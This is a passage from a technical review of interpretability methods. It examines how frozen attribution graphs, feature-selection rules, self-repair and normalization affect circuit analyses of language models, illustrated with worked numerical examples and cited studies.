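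The two scoring methods also chose different circuits. For the same task, both methods selected, on average, 23% of the components that either selected, and 16% of the neurons. With integrated gradients alone, the component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. Ablating either method's circuit usually did more damage than ablating random units, so passing an ablation test doesn't show that a circuit is the only good description of a task. The methods differ in more than freezing, and the study doesn't show how much of their disagreement comes from freezing.

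The low recurrence of neurons and features that Li and Subramani found is a reason not to generalize from a single attribution graph, however well it predicts interventions on its own prompt. They didn't test attribution graphs directly, though.

### Transcoder errors and freezing errors

A graph can also make a wrong prediction because its transcoder computes the right output in the wrong way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) calls this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to different sorting algorithms producing the same sorted list.

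Suppose an MLP adds two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are always both 0 or both 1 in the training data. A transcoder can match it perfectly on that data with a single feature that reads *a* and outputs 2*a*. When both inputs are 1, the graph attributes the whole output of 2 to *a* and none to *b*, but removing either input from the original MLP lowers its output by 1. The example has no attention and no reconstruction error, so neither unfreezing the network nor adding error terms would correct the graph.

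Cross-layer transcoders also risk hiding the intermediate steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small network that computes Boolean functions by a known method. The transcoders could turn a computation with several successive steps into a sum of single-step ones, and the resulting explanation still matched the network's behavior. A plausible reason is that a single feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller training penalty than a chain of active features. The shortened Copenhagen path may be an example.

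Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found a milder mismatch in a real model. It applies a cross-layer transcoder to GPT-2 small on the kind of war-date prompt that Dunefsky and colleagues used, with 1711 as the starting year. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" instead promotes large numbers, largely regardless of the starting year. It promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributes only when the last two digits of the starting year are between 6 and 14, and promotes answers from about 10 to 30. These results suggest that the dictionary divides the computation differently from the model's own neurons, but they don't prove that the graph is wrong, because, as Goodfire notes, features may behave differently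 in combination.

### The test that would settle the dispute

To separate these errors, a researcher could make the same intervention in four versions of the network, unfreezing one part at a time.

| Version | MLPs | Normalization | Attention | Error that appears at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local replacement model | transcoder and constant errors | frozen | frozen | |
| Original, both frozen | original | frozen | frozen | transcoder |
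| Original, attention frozen | original | live | frozen | frozen normalization |
| Original, live | original | live | live | frozen attention |

Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the original under frozen attention, so their figures combine the transcoder and normalization errors. Testing the original with both attention and normalization frozen would show whether they are right to attribute the errors in size to normalization. The most important comparison for this dispute is between frozen and live attention in the original model, which needs only one more forward pass per intervention.

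Testing against the live model alone isn't enough, because errors can cancel. In the two-position head, a faulty transcoder might predict that the output will fall by 1.25 when x drops from 1 to 0. This matches the live result, but the output falls by 1.5 when attention is clamped, so only the clamped test reveals the fault.

The researcher should choose the features and layer ranges before seeing any results. Setting features to zero would test the sizes of the edges, but multiplying them by large negative factors doesn't. The researcher should also score direct edges and knock-on effects separately, so that results guaranteed in advance don't raise the average.

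The prompts should include copying and multiple-choice questions as well as factual recall, because the error from frozen attention probably varies widely. It was small for the whole-state swaps in *Whose Effect Is It?* and large in the addition experiment.

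## What happens when an intervention switches units on or off

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues include only features that were active on the prompt, as do the more recent graphs in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). This list of active features is frozen too. If an intervention switches a feature on or off, the list is out of date. How much this matters depends on the rule that determines which units are active.

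### Three selection rules

Each unit first computes a score, its pre-activation. An active unit passes its score on, and an inactive one outputs zero.

| Rule | Active if the score is | Activation at the switching point | Distance from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above 0 | changes smoothly from 0 | the score itself |
| JumpReLU | above the feature's own threshold | jumps by the threshold | score minus threshold |
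| TopK | positive and among the k largest | jumps by about the kth largest score | score minus the nearest rival's score across the cutoff |

Suppose a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.0 receives 0.7 from one earlier feature and 0.5 from another, so its activation is 1.2. Removing the second source lowers the input to 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the activation drops to 0. According to the graph, it should be 0.7, as it would be for a ReLU unit. Halving the second source also drops the activation to 0, because the input is then only 0.95.

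The edges still give the correct score, which falls to 0.7. Treating that score as an activation is a mistake that affects every path that continues through the feature. If the feature adds twice its activation to a logit, the path from the second source has a value of 1.0, but removing that source lowers the logit by 2.4.

With TopK, a feature can also become active or inactive without any change in its own score, because only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features stay active.

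### Why a ReLU network is linear only within a region

Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

output = 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(4 − x)

Both units are active when x is between 1 and 4, where the output equals x + 2. At x = 3, the output is 5. Setting x to 0 switches the first unit off, so the network outputs 4 instead of the 2 that the formula x + 2 gives.

With many inputs, each unit's on or off state adds an inequality, and the input points that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with flat sides. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the linear map's "region of validity". Derivatives don't change inside the region, so *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) trains networks to have larger regions.

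Without such training, the regions can be small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in inverse proportion. An intervention in a large ReLU network will therefore probably cross many boundaries.

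Crossing a region boundary causes little error at first. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that neighboring regions almost always have different slopes, but the output is continuous, so the error starts at zero at the boundary and grows with distance. In the two-unit network, moving x just past the boundary to 0.9 gives an output of 3.1, while the formula gives 2.9.

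A transformer has no regions where it is linear, but the local replacement model is linear as long as the same features stay active. Its output can jump when a feature switches on or off, because the features use JumpReLU.

### How often removing a feature changes the selection

Li (2026) measured this problem for TopK in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using pairs of sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at two neighboring layers of a small language model. Most pairs came from public releases for Pythia-70M, where each autoencoder has 32,768 features and selects 16 at each position. Li changed one active feature at the first layer, ran the model's next block, and recorded which features were active at the second layer.

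On five public pairs, setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases, and multiplying it by four changed the selection in 95% to 99%. Interventions as strong as those in the steering experiments described earlier would therefore rarely leave a selection like this unchanged.

When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, on average. To see why, suppose k = 2 and three features have scores of 3.0, 1.1 and 1.0. If removing an earlier feature lowers the second score by 0.2, to 0.9, the third feature replaces the second in the selection.

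| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations before | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Scores after | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Graph's prediction | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Actual activations after | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

One score changed by 0.2, but two activations changed by 1.1 and 1.0. In Li's data, when a feature switched on or off, its activation typically changed six to ten times as much as its score.

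### Selecting again

Li defines a feature's margin as its distance from switching on or off. In the example, the second feature's margin is 0.1 and the third's is −0.1. Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the scores, including those of inactive features, and then picks the k largest again. This gives the exact answer in the example.

The margin graph and the standard graph both use the ordinary gradient through the block, with no stop-gradients on attention or normalization. They differ only in how they handle the predicted scores, so comparing them isolates the effect of freezing the selection. Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change in activations, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1. The table shows median errors.

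| Pair of autoencoders | Feature removed: standard → margin graph | Feature reduced by a tenth: standard → margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2, TopK | 0.803 → 0.073 | 0.013 → 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 → 0.121 | 0.017 → 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5, TopK | 0.784 → 0.106 | 0.020 → 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 → 0.032 | 0.007 → 0.005 |
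| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 → 0.128 | 0.018 → 0.010 |
| The same model and layers, ReLU | 0.075 → 0.022 | 0.003 → 0.002 |

When a whole feature was removed, the standard TopK graphs were only slightly more accurate than a prediction of no change. The ReLU graph was much more accurate, even though removing a feature moved at least one other across zero in 69% of cases. The features that crossed accounted for only about 5% of the squared change. The ReLU autoencoders came from a different release with different training, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, a large gap is expected mathematically, because a ReLU feature is already close to zero when it switches.

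Li also tried recomputing attention weights exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do. On the layer 3 and 4 pair, this reduced the standard graph's error only from 0.739 to 0.731. When combined with selecting again, it reduced the margin graph's error from 0.121 to 0.072. So over a single layer, the frozen selection caused much more error than the linear treatment of attention. These results don't show that freezing attention completely would have been harmless.

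The advantage shrinks when a researcher removes several features at once, because the block's curvature then distorts the predicted scores. When Li removed all 16 active features on the layer 3 and 4 pair, the margin graph had a slightly higher error than the standard one, 0.670 against 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection had an error of 0.124.

### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

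Li then found that more accurate predictions of feature activations did not lead to more accurate predictions of the model's output. The test used subject-verb agreement on the layer 3 and 4 pair, with 200 prompts. For each intervention, Li wrote the predicted activations into the model at layer 4 and let the rest of the model run. Li then compared the resulting change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the change that the real intervention caused. The averages below cover the 4,893 interventions with a large enough real effect.

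| Activations written into the model | Mean error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations, from a rerun | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even using the exact activations gave worse results than predicting no change, so bad predictions can't be the main cause. Li traces the problem to the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the part of the residual stream that its active features don't capture. The test held this part at its pre-intervention value.

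The three-feature example shows why. Suppose the features' directions are perpendicular, and the residual stream contains exactly the amounts given by the scores. Before the intervention, the stream contains 1.1 of the second direction and 1.0 of the third, and the autoencoder captures the 1.1 and leaves the 1.0 in its reconstruction error. The intervention changes the stream only slightly, to 0.9 of the second direction and 1.0 of the third, but the autoencoder now captures the 1.0 and leaves the 0.9 in its error.

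Combining the correct new activations with the old error removes the second direction and counts the third twice, giving values of 0 and 2.0. The standard graph's activations are wrong, but they give the correct values, 0.9 and 1.0.

In Li's measurements, the features that switched on or off produced a change in the residual stream 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's real change. A change in the reconstruction error canceled the excess. Once Li also updated that error, the exact activations necessarily reproduced the real effect.

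The result means that when a feature in a TopK autoencoder switches on or off, the dictionary's description of the model can change while the model itself changes little. A ReLU unit inside the original network is different because its state directly controls what later layers receive. A researcher who wants to know which features will be active after an intervention should rerun the TopK selection. The frozen selection predicted the output better than a new selection did, although Li tested only one task and one pair of autoencoders.

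The same problem affects chains of features. Li predicted activations two layers ahead by converting the predicted features at the middle layer back into a residual vector and passing it through the next block. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. When Li instead carried the change forward in the residual stream, without converting it into features at the middle layer, the error fell to 0.053.

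### What carries over to transcoder graphs

Li studied small models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the graphs connect autoencoders rather than transcoders. The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, so a feature can't be switched off just because other features are more active. Li didn't test JumpReLU dictionaries, and the 74% to 89% figures may be far too high or too low for them.

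Transcoder features also replace the MLP's computation, whereas autoencoder features represent what is already in the residual stream. The residual stream in a transcoder graph keeps everything that earlier layers added, so a change can reach later layers without passing through the dictionary at each layer. But if a transcoder feature drops suddenly from 1.2 to 0, the original MLP, which often has a smooth activation function, may change only gradually. The graph's error term is constant, so it can't correct the mismatch.

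### Features that matter because they are off

A feature can also affect an answer by staying inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain why the model invents an answer to a particular question, a researcher has to find out what kept the "can't answer" features off, but a standard attribution graph doesn't include these inactive features.

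Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 2 from general features of a question and −1.5 from a feature for a famous name. These inputs sum to 0.5, so the feature is inactive and has no node in the attribution graph. The −1.5 input has no edge either, because it has no target node. Removing the famous-name feature would raise the sum to 2 and switch the inactive feature on, but nothing in the graph would lead a researcher to expect this.

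Graphs show suppression when the target has a node. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that basketball features had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Mazur and colleagues also found negative edges in an image generator, from features that suppressed a competing concept. To switch between concepts, they had to change both the features that were present and those suppressing the alternative.

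If researchers already suspect that an inactive feature matters, they can add it to the graph by hand. To find the "can't answer" features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This narrows tens of millions of inactive features to a manageable list, but loses the advantage of working from a single prompt. A different contrasting prompt could also reveal different features.

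Ameisen and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs no second prompt, which is to look for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. Li's margin graph does a similar search for autoencoders by predicting which inactive features will enter when a given feature is removed or weakened. On the five public pairs, 80% to 90% of the features it predicted would enter did so, and it predicted 82% to 92% of those that entered. On the layer 3 and 4 pair, choosing inactive features only by their closeness to the cutoff was right just 43% of the time, even when Li supplied the correct number to choose.

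With TopK, this kind of search picks up many features that turn on because a rival dropped out, which is little evidence of suppression. It can also miss features with more than one suppressor. If two famous-name features each contribute −1.5 to the "can't answer" feature above, its score is −1. Removing either one raises the score only to 0.5, so the feature stays off.

Inactive features also matter when researchers compare dictionaries. Li trained several autoencoders from different random starting points and rewrote the features of one as combinations of another's. The rewritten graph reproduced 85% of the original, measured by squared size, when it used all of the second dictionary's features, but only 47% when it used just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference. Which features a graph shows therefore depends partly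 on small score differences that vary between training runs.

### How far margins can bound a graph's validity

For the local replacement model, margins give an exact limit. Suppose a researcher gradually turns a feature down from its original value to zero. Every later score moves in a straight line until some feature reaches its threshold. The graph is therefore exact up to this fraction of the full change:

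smallest value of (distance to threshold) / (predicted change in score)

The minimum runs over all features whose scores are moving toward their thresholds, and the predicted change must include effects along every path. In the JumpReLU example, the score is 0.2 above the threshold and removing the second source would lower it by 0.5, so the graph is exact for the first 40% of the removal.

The calculation also has to include inactive features, because any of them might switch on. With tens of millions of features, the smallest ratio could be close to zero even if the feature that switches has no effect on the answer. A more useful calculation would also account for how far each activation jumps and how strongly the feature connects to the output.

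In the live network, scores don't move in straight lines. Li proves a bound on how far they can depart from the prediction. If v is the change to the residual stream, e_j is feature j's encoder vector, and L limits how quickly the block's derivatives change along v, then

error in score j ≤ ½ · L · ‖e_j‖ · ‖v‖²

A feature is guaranteed to keep its predicted state if its predicted margin is larger than its own maximum possible error plus the largest possible error of any feature on the other side of the cutoff. The error bound scales with the square of the intervention's size, so halving the intervention reduces the maximum possible error to a quarter.

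Nobody knows L exactly, so Li estimated it from the derivatives at three points along each change. This estimate could miss a sharper bend elsewhere. Li also rejected interventions above a certain size. With these rules, Li accepted 59% to 87% of the predicted states across three intervention strengths. None of the roughly 668 million accepted predictions was wrong.

That perfect record is less useful than it sounds because most of the predictions concern features that were inactive and stayed inactive. When Li removed a whole feature on the public pairs, the rules could confirm only 5.5% to 29% of the features predicted to be active. The bound also weakens quickly for larger interventions. In one of Li's own autoencoder pairs, it determined 23% of states when two features were removed together, but only about one in 80,000 when eight were removed.

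Margins are therefore better for identifying fragile predictions than for guaranteeing a whole graph. They also concern only which features are active, and Li's output test shows that correctly predicting the active features doesn't ensure a good prediction of what the model will do. For a few interventions, a rerun is simpler. On a graphics processor, Li needed about 10 milliseconds to build the margin graph and predict 48 interventions at one position, and about 3 milliseconds to compute the same 48 results exactly.

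## Should a network's compensation count as part of an effect?

When a researcher removes part of a network, the rest often compensates for some of the loss, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Frozen and live analyses then give conflicting results, because the removed part looks important when everything else is held fixed but dispensable when the live network is rerun. The Name Mover heads of the indirect-object circuit had the largest direct effects on the correct answer, yet removing all three reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%.

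Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's own direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families on ordinary text, so it isn't limited to narrow tasks. It varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

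Whether the 0.3 counts as part of the head's effect depends on what the researcher wants to know and where the 0.3 comes from. It can come from normalization, the softmax inside attention, or later heads and MLPs.

### Normalization rescales what is left

Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), the network divides it by its length of 5, and the logit is the sum of the resulting entries, 7/5 = 1.4. Removing the 4 leaves (3, 0). With the denominator frozen at 5, the logit falls by 0.8, to 0.6. If the network recomputes the length, the denominator shrinks to 3 and the logit falls by only 0.4, to 1. The fall is smaller because the new denominator raises the contribution of the 3 from 0.6 to 1, even though no other component has changed its output.

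Rushing and Nanda give the general formula, where S is the denominator before the removal and S′ the denominator after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In the example, this is (5/3 − 1) × 1.4 − (5/3) × 0.8 = 0.93 − 1.33 = −0.4. The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the loss, which the smaller denominator also enlarges.

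Normalization can add back more than the removal took away. If the second entry has a weight of only 1/5 in the logit, the logit starts at (3 + 0.8)/5 = 0.76. Removing the 4 raises it to 1, although the 4 was contributing 0.16. Rushing and Nanda saw the same thing with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalization can respond. When they replaced the head's output with zeros, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head's direct effect had been positive.

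The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Another last-layer head was tested on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The denominator shrank on 91% of these tokens when the replacement was the head's output from unrelated text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zeros. Some of a network's apparent resilience therefore comes from the ablation itself.

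Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for "around 30%", but they describe this percentage in two different ways. They measured it as a share of the head's direct effect, computed token by token with values outside 0 to 100% cut off, but their summary gives it as a share of the self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1, the total self-repair is 0.5 and normalization's part is 0.3, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the self-repair. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measure of its size.

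### Softmax hands the weight to a duplicate

Attention can compensate within a single head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to two positions that both supply the value 1, and almost no weight to a third position with the value 0. The output is 1. If the attention pattern is frozen, each of the first two positions contributes half of that output. If a researcher instead removes either position's attention score, the softmax shifts its weight to the other position and the output stays at 1. Removing both scores shifts the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

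Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and prove that the gradient misses it as well. Let a_j be the attention scores, s_j the weights after the softmax, z the model's output, and g_k the slope of z with respect to the weight s_k. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

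∂s_j/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j)

∂s_k/∂a_j = −s_j s_k for every other position k

The chain rule adds up the consequences for the output:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j) g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j s_k g_k

Because the weights sum to one, 1 − s_j equals the sum of the other weights, and the expression simplifies to

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

Two positions with the same value have the same slope, so g_j − g_k is zero for that pair. The third position has a different slope, but its weight s_k is close to zero. Every term is therefore zero or tiny, even though the output depends heavily on the weights of the first two positions.

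The underestimated features are those that set the attention scores through queries and keys. Freezing the attention pattern gives them no credit, the plain gradient gives them almost none, and removing them one at a time gives them none. Edin and colleagues compare this to Pearl's story of a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone would not save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would attribute the death to neither.

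To see how common this is, they took the most important 1% of attention weights and counted the cases where every position with a weight above 0.01 had nearly the same slope. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

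### Later components take over, or stop cancelling

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation between layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking what sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect on the answer, measured with the normalization denominator frozen, to the damage done by replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt. For most layers and prompts, replacement did less damage than the direct effect implied. They had expected it to do at least as much, since replacement also deprives later layers of their input.

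McGrath and colleagues found that, in one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute far more. They named this the Hydra effect. At middle layers, the response of later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation for losing it explained 92% of the variance. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 acquired its backup heads from dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but the model McGrath and colleagues tested had been trained without dropout.

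Two separate mechanisms produce these numbers. McGrath and colleagues describe them with a small model in which an input u sets x, and the output is

y = x + f

In backup, f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is removed. In erasure, f is always −x, so a later component cancels whatever x writes. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, but y is u in backup and 0 in erasure. Both occurred in the real model. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that had been pushing the favored answer down and pushed it down less once the attention layer promoting it was removed.

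A frozen explanation can capture erasure but not a backup head's takeover. Erasure happens in the original run, so an attribution graph can show it as a path that passes through a suppressing feature and reaches the logit with a negative sign. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, the two paths sum to 0.3, which is also how much the logit would fall if the early component were removed. The direct effect alone is 1. A backup head does little in the original run and takes over only after the removal, so analyzing the original run can't reveal the takeover.

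Rushing and Nanda traced much of the erasure to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the last-layer neuron that compensated most offset a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated most changed from prompt to prompt.

Cancellation is also common in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, these vectors partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and a minimum of −0.4. Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. OLMo 7B learned this pattern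 during training, showing no sign of it 5% of the way through and beginning to show it by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers remove part of what the previous layer adds, which would help explain why steering a model takes exaggerated feature values. They found no such correction in GPT-2, but GPT-2 still has backup heads, so correction between neighboring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

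Backup heads may have regular jobs of their own. Rushing and Nanda found that the "backup" Name Movers also copy names in ordinary text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the original Name Movers read, the backups began copying names on the indirect-object task too. One explanation is that several heads can do the job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job. This account doesn't cover every head, since induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't appear to have replacements.

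This kind of compensation also changes how many components a researcher has to alter. That may be why Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment when they froze the other heads' attention patterns.

### Scoring components as if their substitutes were gone too

Edin and colleagues built a method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), that estimates the effect of removing interacting components together. It needs no extra passes compared with attribution patching, and changes the backward pass in three ways:

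1. It recomputes each softmax at a temperature of 2, which means halving the scores first, and uses the flatter weights to compute the gradient.
2. It freezes normalization denominators.
3. It halves the gradient at products, as the half rule does, including the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values.

The first change lets credit flow back to queries and keys, which a frozen pattern does not. If the three weights in the earlier example are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient formula gives about 0.005 for each of the two large scores. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the formula gives 0.031. Edin and colleagues chose this change by experiment rather than deriving it from the joint effect, then confirmed that it tracks joint removal better than the plain gradient does.

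GIM was tested on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The six datasets covered question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. The main measure is the average fall in the output, as a fraction of its original value, when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced with blanks one after another. A larger fall is better. The table shows averages over the six datasets for the five models on which GIM's parts were tested separately.

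| Model | Plain gradient | Plus frozen normalization | GIM without frozen normalization | Full GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Freezing normalization on its own barely changed the average score, which rose from 0.38 to 0.39. It raised the score in 16 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 13. It made a larger difference within GIM, where removing it lowered the average from 0.67 to 0.55. Removing the halving rule lowered the average most, to 0.36. Removing the softmax change, which the researchers had designed to address attention self-repair, lowered it only to 0.66. GIM's success on this measure is therefore weak evidence that attention self-repair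 had been the main problem.

The measure is also biased toward one side of the dispute. It blanks out many tokens together, so methods do better if their scores predict the effect of joint removal. A method that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each token alone could do worse.

A similar measurement question arises on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where GIM selected connections between components in four models. Its circuits averaged 2.13 on a measure where 1 means matching the full model's logit difference, compared with 1.56 for a version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for attribution patching. GIM's circuits scored above 1 because GIM was good at leaving out components that work against the answer. On a second measure, distance from the full model's behavior, GIM and integrated gradients tied at 0.07. Edin and colleagues object that methods score worse on this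 measure for correctly finding components with negative effects.

### Models that run without LayerNorm

If normalization distorts measured effects, a model without it should behave differently. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) produced such a model by fine-tuning GPT-2 small on 500 million tokens while gradually removing its normalization layers, which raised the prediction loss by about 0.05. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. It replaced each normalization denominator with a constant, one block at a time, because replacing all of them at once broke the model.

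This goes further than freezing because these models use the same constant for every input, which leaves no denominator that an ablation could change.

On text filtered to exclude tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, the models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model with normalization. On unfiltered text, the largest model failed catastrophically on a few sequences. Baroni and colleagues then used GPT-2 small to test two common measurements.

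One measurement was the direct effect of each attention head on the correct token's logit. The usual estimate freezes the final LayerNorm denominator. Compared with subtracting the head's output and normalizing again, this estimate was off by 49% of the average true effect in the original model and by 58% in a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero, because everything between the final residual stream and the logits is linear. The 49% error is more informative than the zero because it comes from a single denominator, before any later head or MLP can compensate.

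The other measurement was attribution patching on the residual stream, which Nanda had expected normalization to make less accurate. On 480 indirect-object prompts, removing LayerNorm did not improve it. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinear parts limit the method. This result seems at odds with the large gains that Jafari and colleagues reported for RelP on the same model and task. But RelP also freezes the factor inside each activation function, which could explain much of its gain on the residual stream. Edin and colleagues' finding that freezing normalization alone had little effect is consistent with this explanation, although Ali and colleagues got most of their improvement from freezing normalization.

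Removing LayerNorm also disabled confidence neurons, which depend on it. These neurons, in the last MLP layer, write large vectors that barely change which token the model prefers. They lengthen the final vector, so normalization shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less certain. For example, take a logit that is the sum of the first two entries after normalization. If a confidence neuron adds a third entry of 12 to the vector (3, 4), the length rises from 5 to 13 and the logit falls from 7/5 = 1.4 to 7/13 = 0.54. If the denominator is frozen at 5, the logit stays at 1.4 and the neuron's measured contribution is zero.

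In GPT-2 medium, replacing the output of any of the three main confidence neurons with its average raised the loss. The same replacement had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. Freezing normalization can therefore hide an ordinary function of the network as well as remove an unwanted side effect of ablation.

The fine-tuned models are imperfect stand-ins for the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first position normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500. Some of the changes may come from this adaptation rather than from the missing denominators.

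### Matching the measurement to the purpose

Researchers who set compensation aside can point out that the Name Movers supplied most of the answer in the original run, while the backups supplied little. The Name Movers' contribution was real even if another head would have compensated for their removal. Some compensation is also a side effect of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda at first thought self-repair was deliberate, but found that part of it occurs because ablation shortens the vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. They recommend freezing LayerNorm during an ablation, or using path patching, to keep the network closer to its normal states.

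Those who count compensation reply that a network's responses are part of how it works. Neighboring layers correct each other on nearly every token, and confidence neurons act entirely through the normalization denominator. In Kang and colleagues' addition experiment, the model shifted attention away from a number that someone had altered, which looks much more like a check for errors than an artifact. Deleting a component in practice also produces the result with compensation included, whatever the component's direct effect was.

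Both sides are right about different questions.

| Purpose | What should respond | What the examples give |
|---|---|---|
| Describe which parts produced an output | only the chosen paths | the Name Movers supply most of the answer |
| Predict the result of an edit | everything | deleting the Name Movers costs 5% |
| Find every part that can sustain a behavior | everything, after removing parts together | removing both attention scores lowers the output from 1 to 0 |
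| Separate backup from rescaling | heads and MLPs, with denominators frozen | removing the 4 from (3, 4) lowers the logit by 0.8, with no repair |

Circuit search lies between the first two purposes. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair usually does limited harm there, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would still stand out if repair hid half of their effect. But if the network almost completely repairs the loss of a component, ranking components by live ablation will leave that component out of the circuit. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to be robust to losing it.

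Joint removal would detect such components, but a researcher has to decide which ones to remove together. GIM assumes that any change affects all the interacting attention scores. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and say the joint effect is the right target only when the change would affect several scores at once. This is hard to determine for a change in an early layer, because the number of paths to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.
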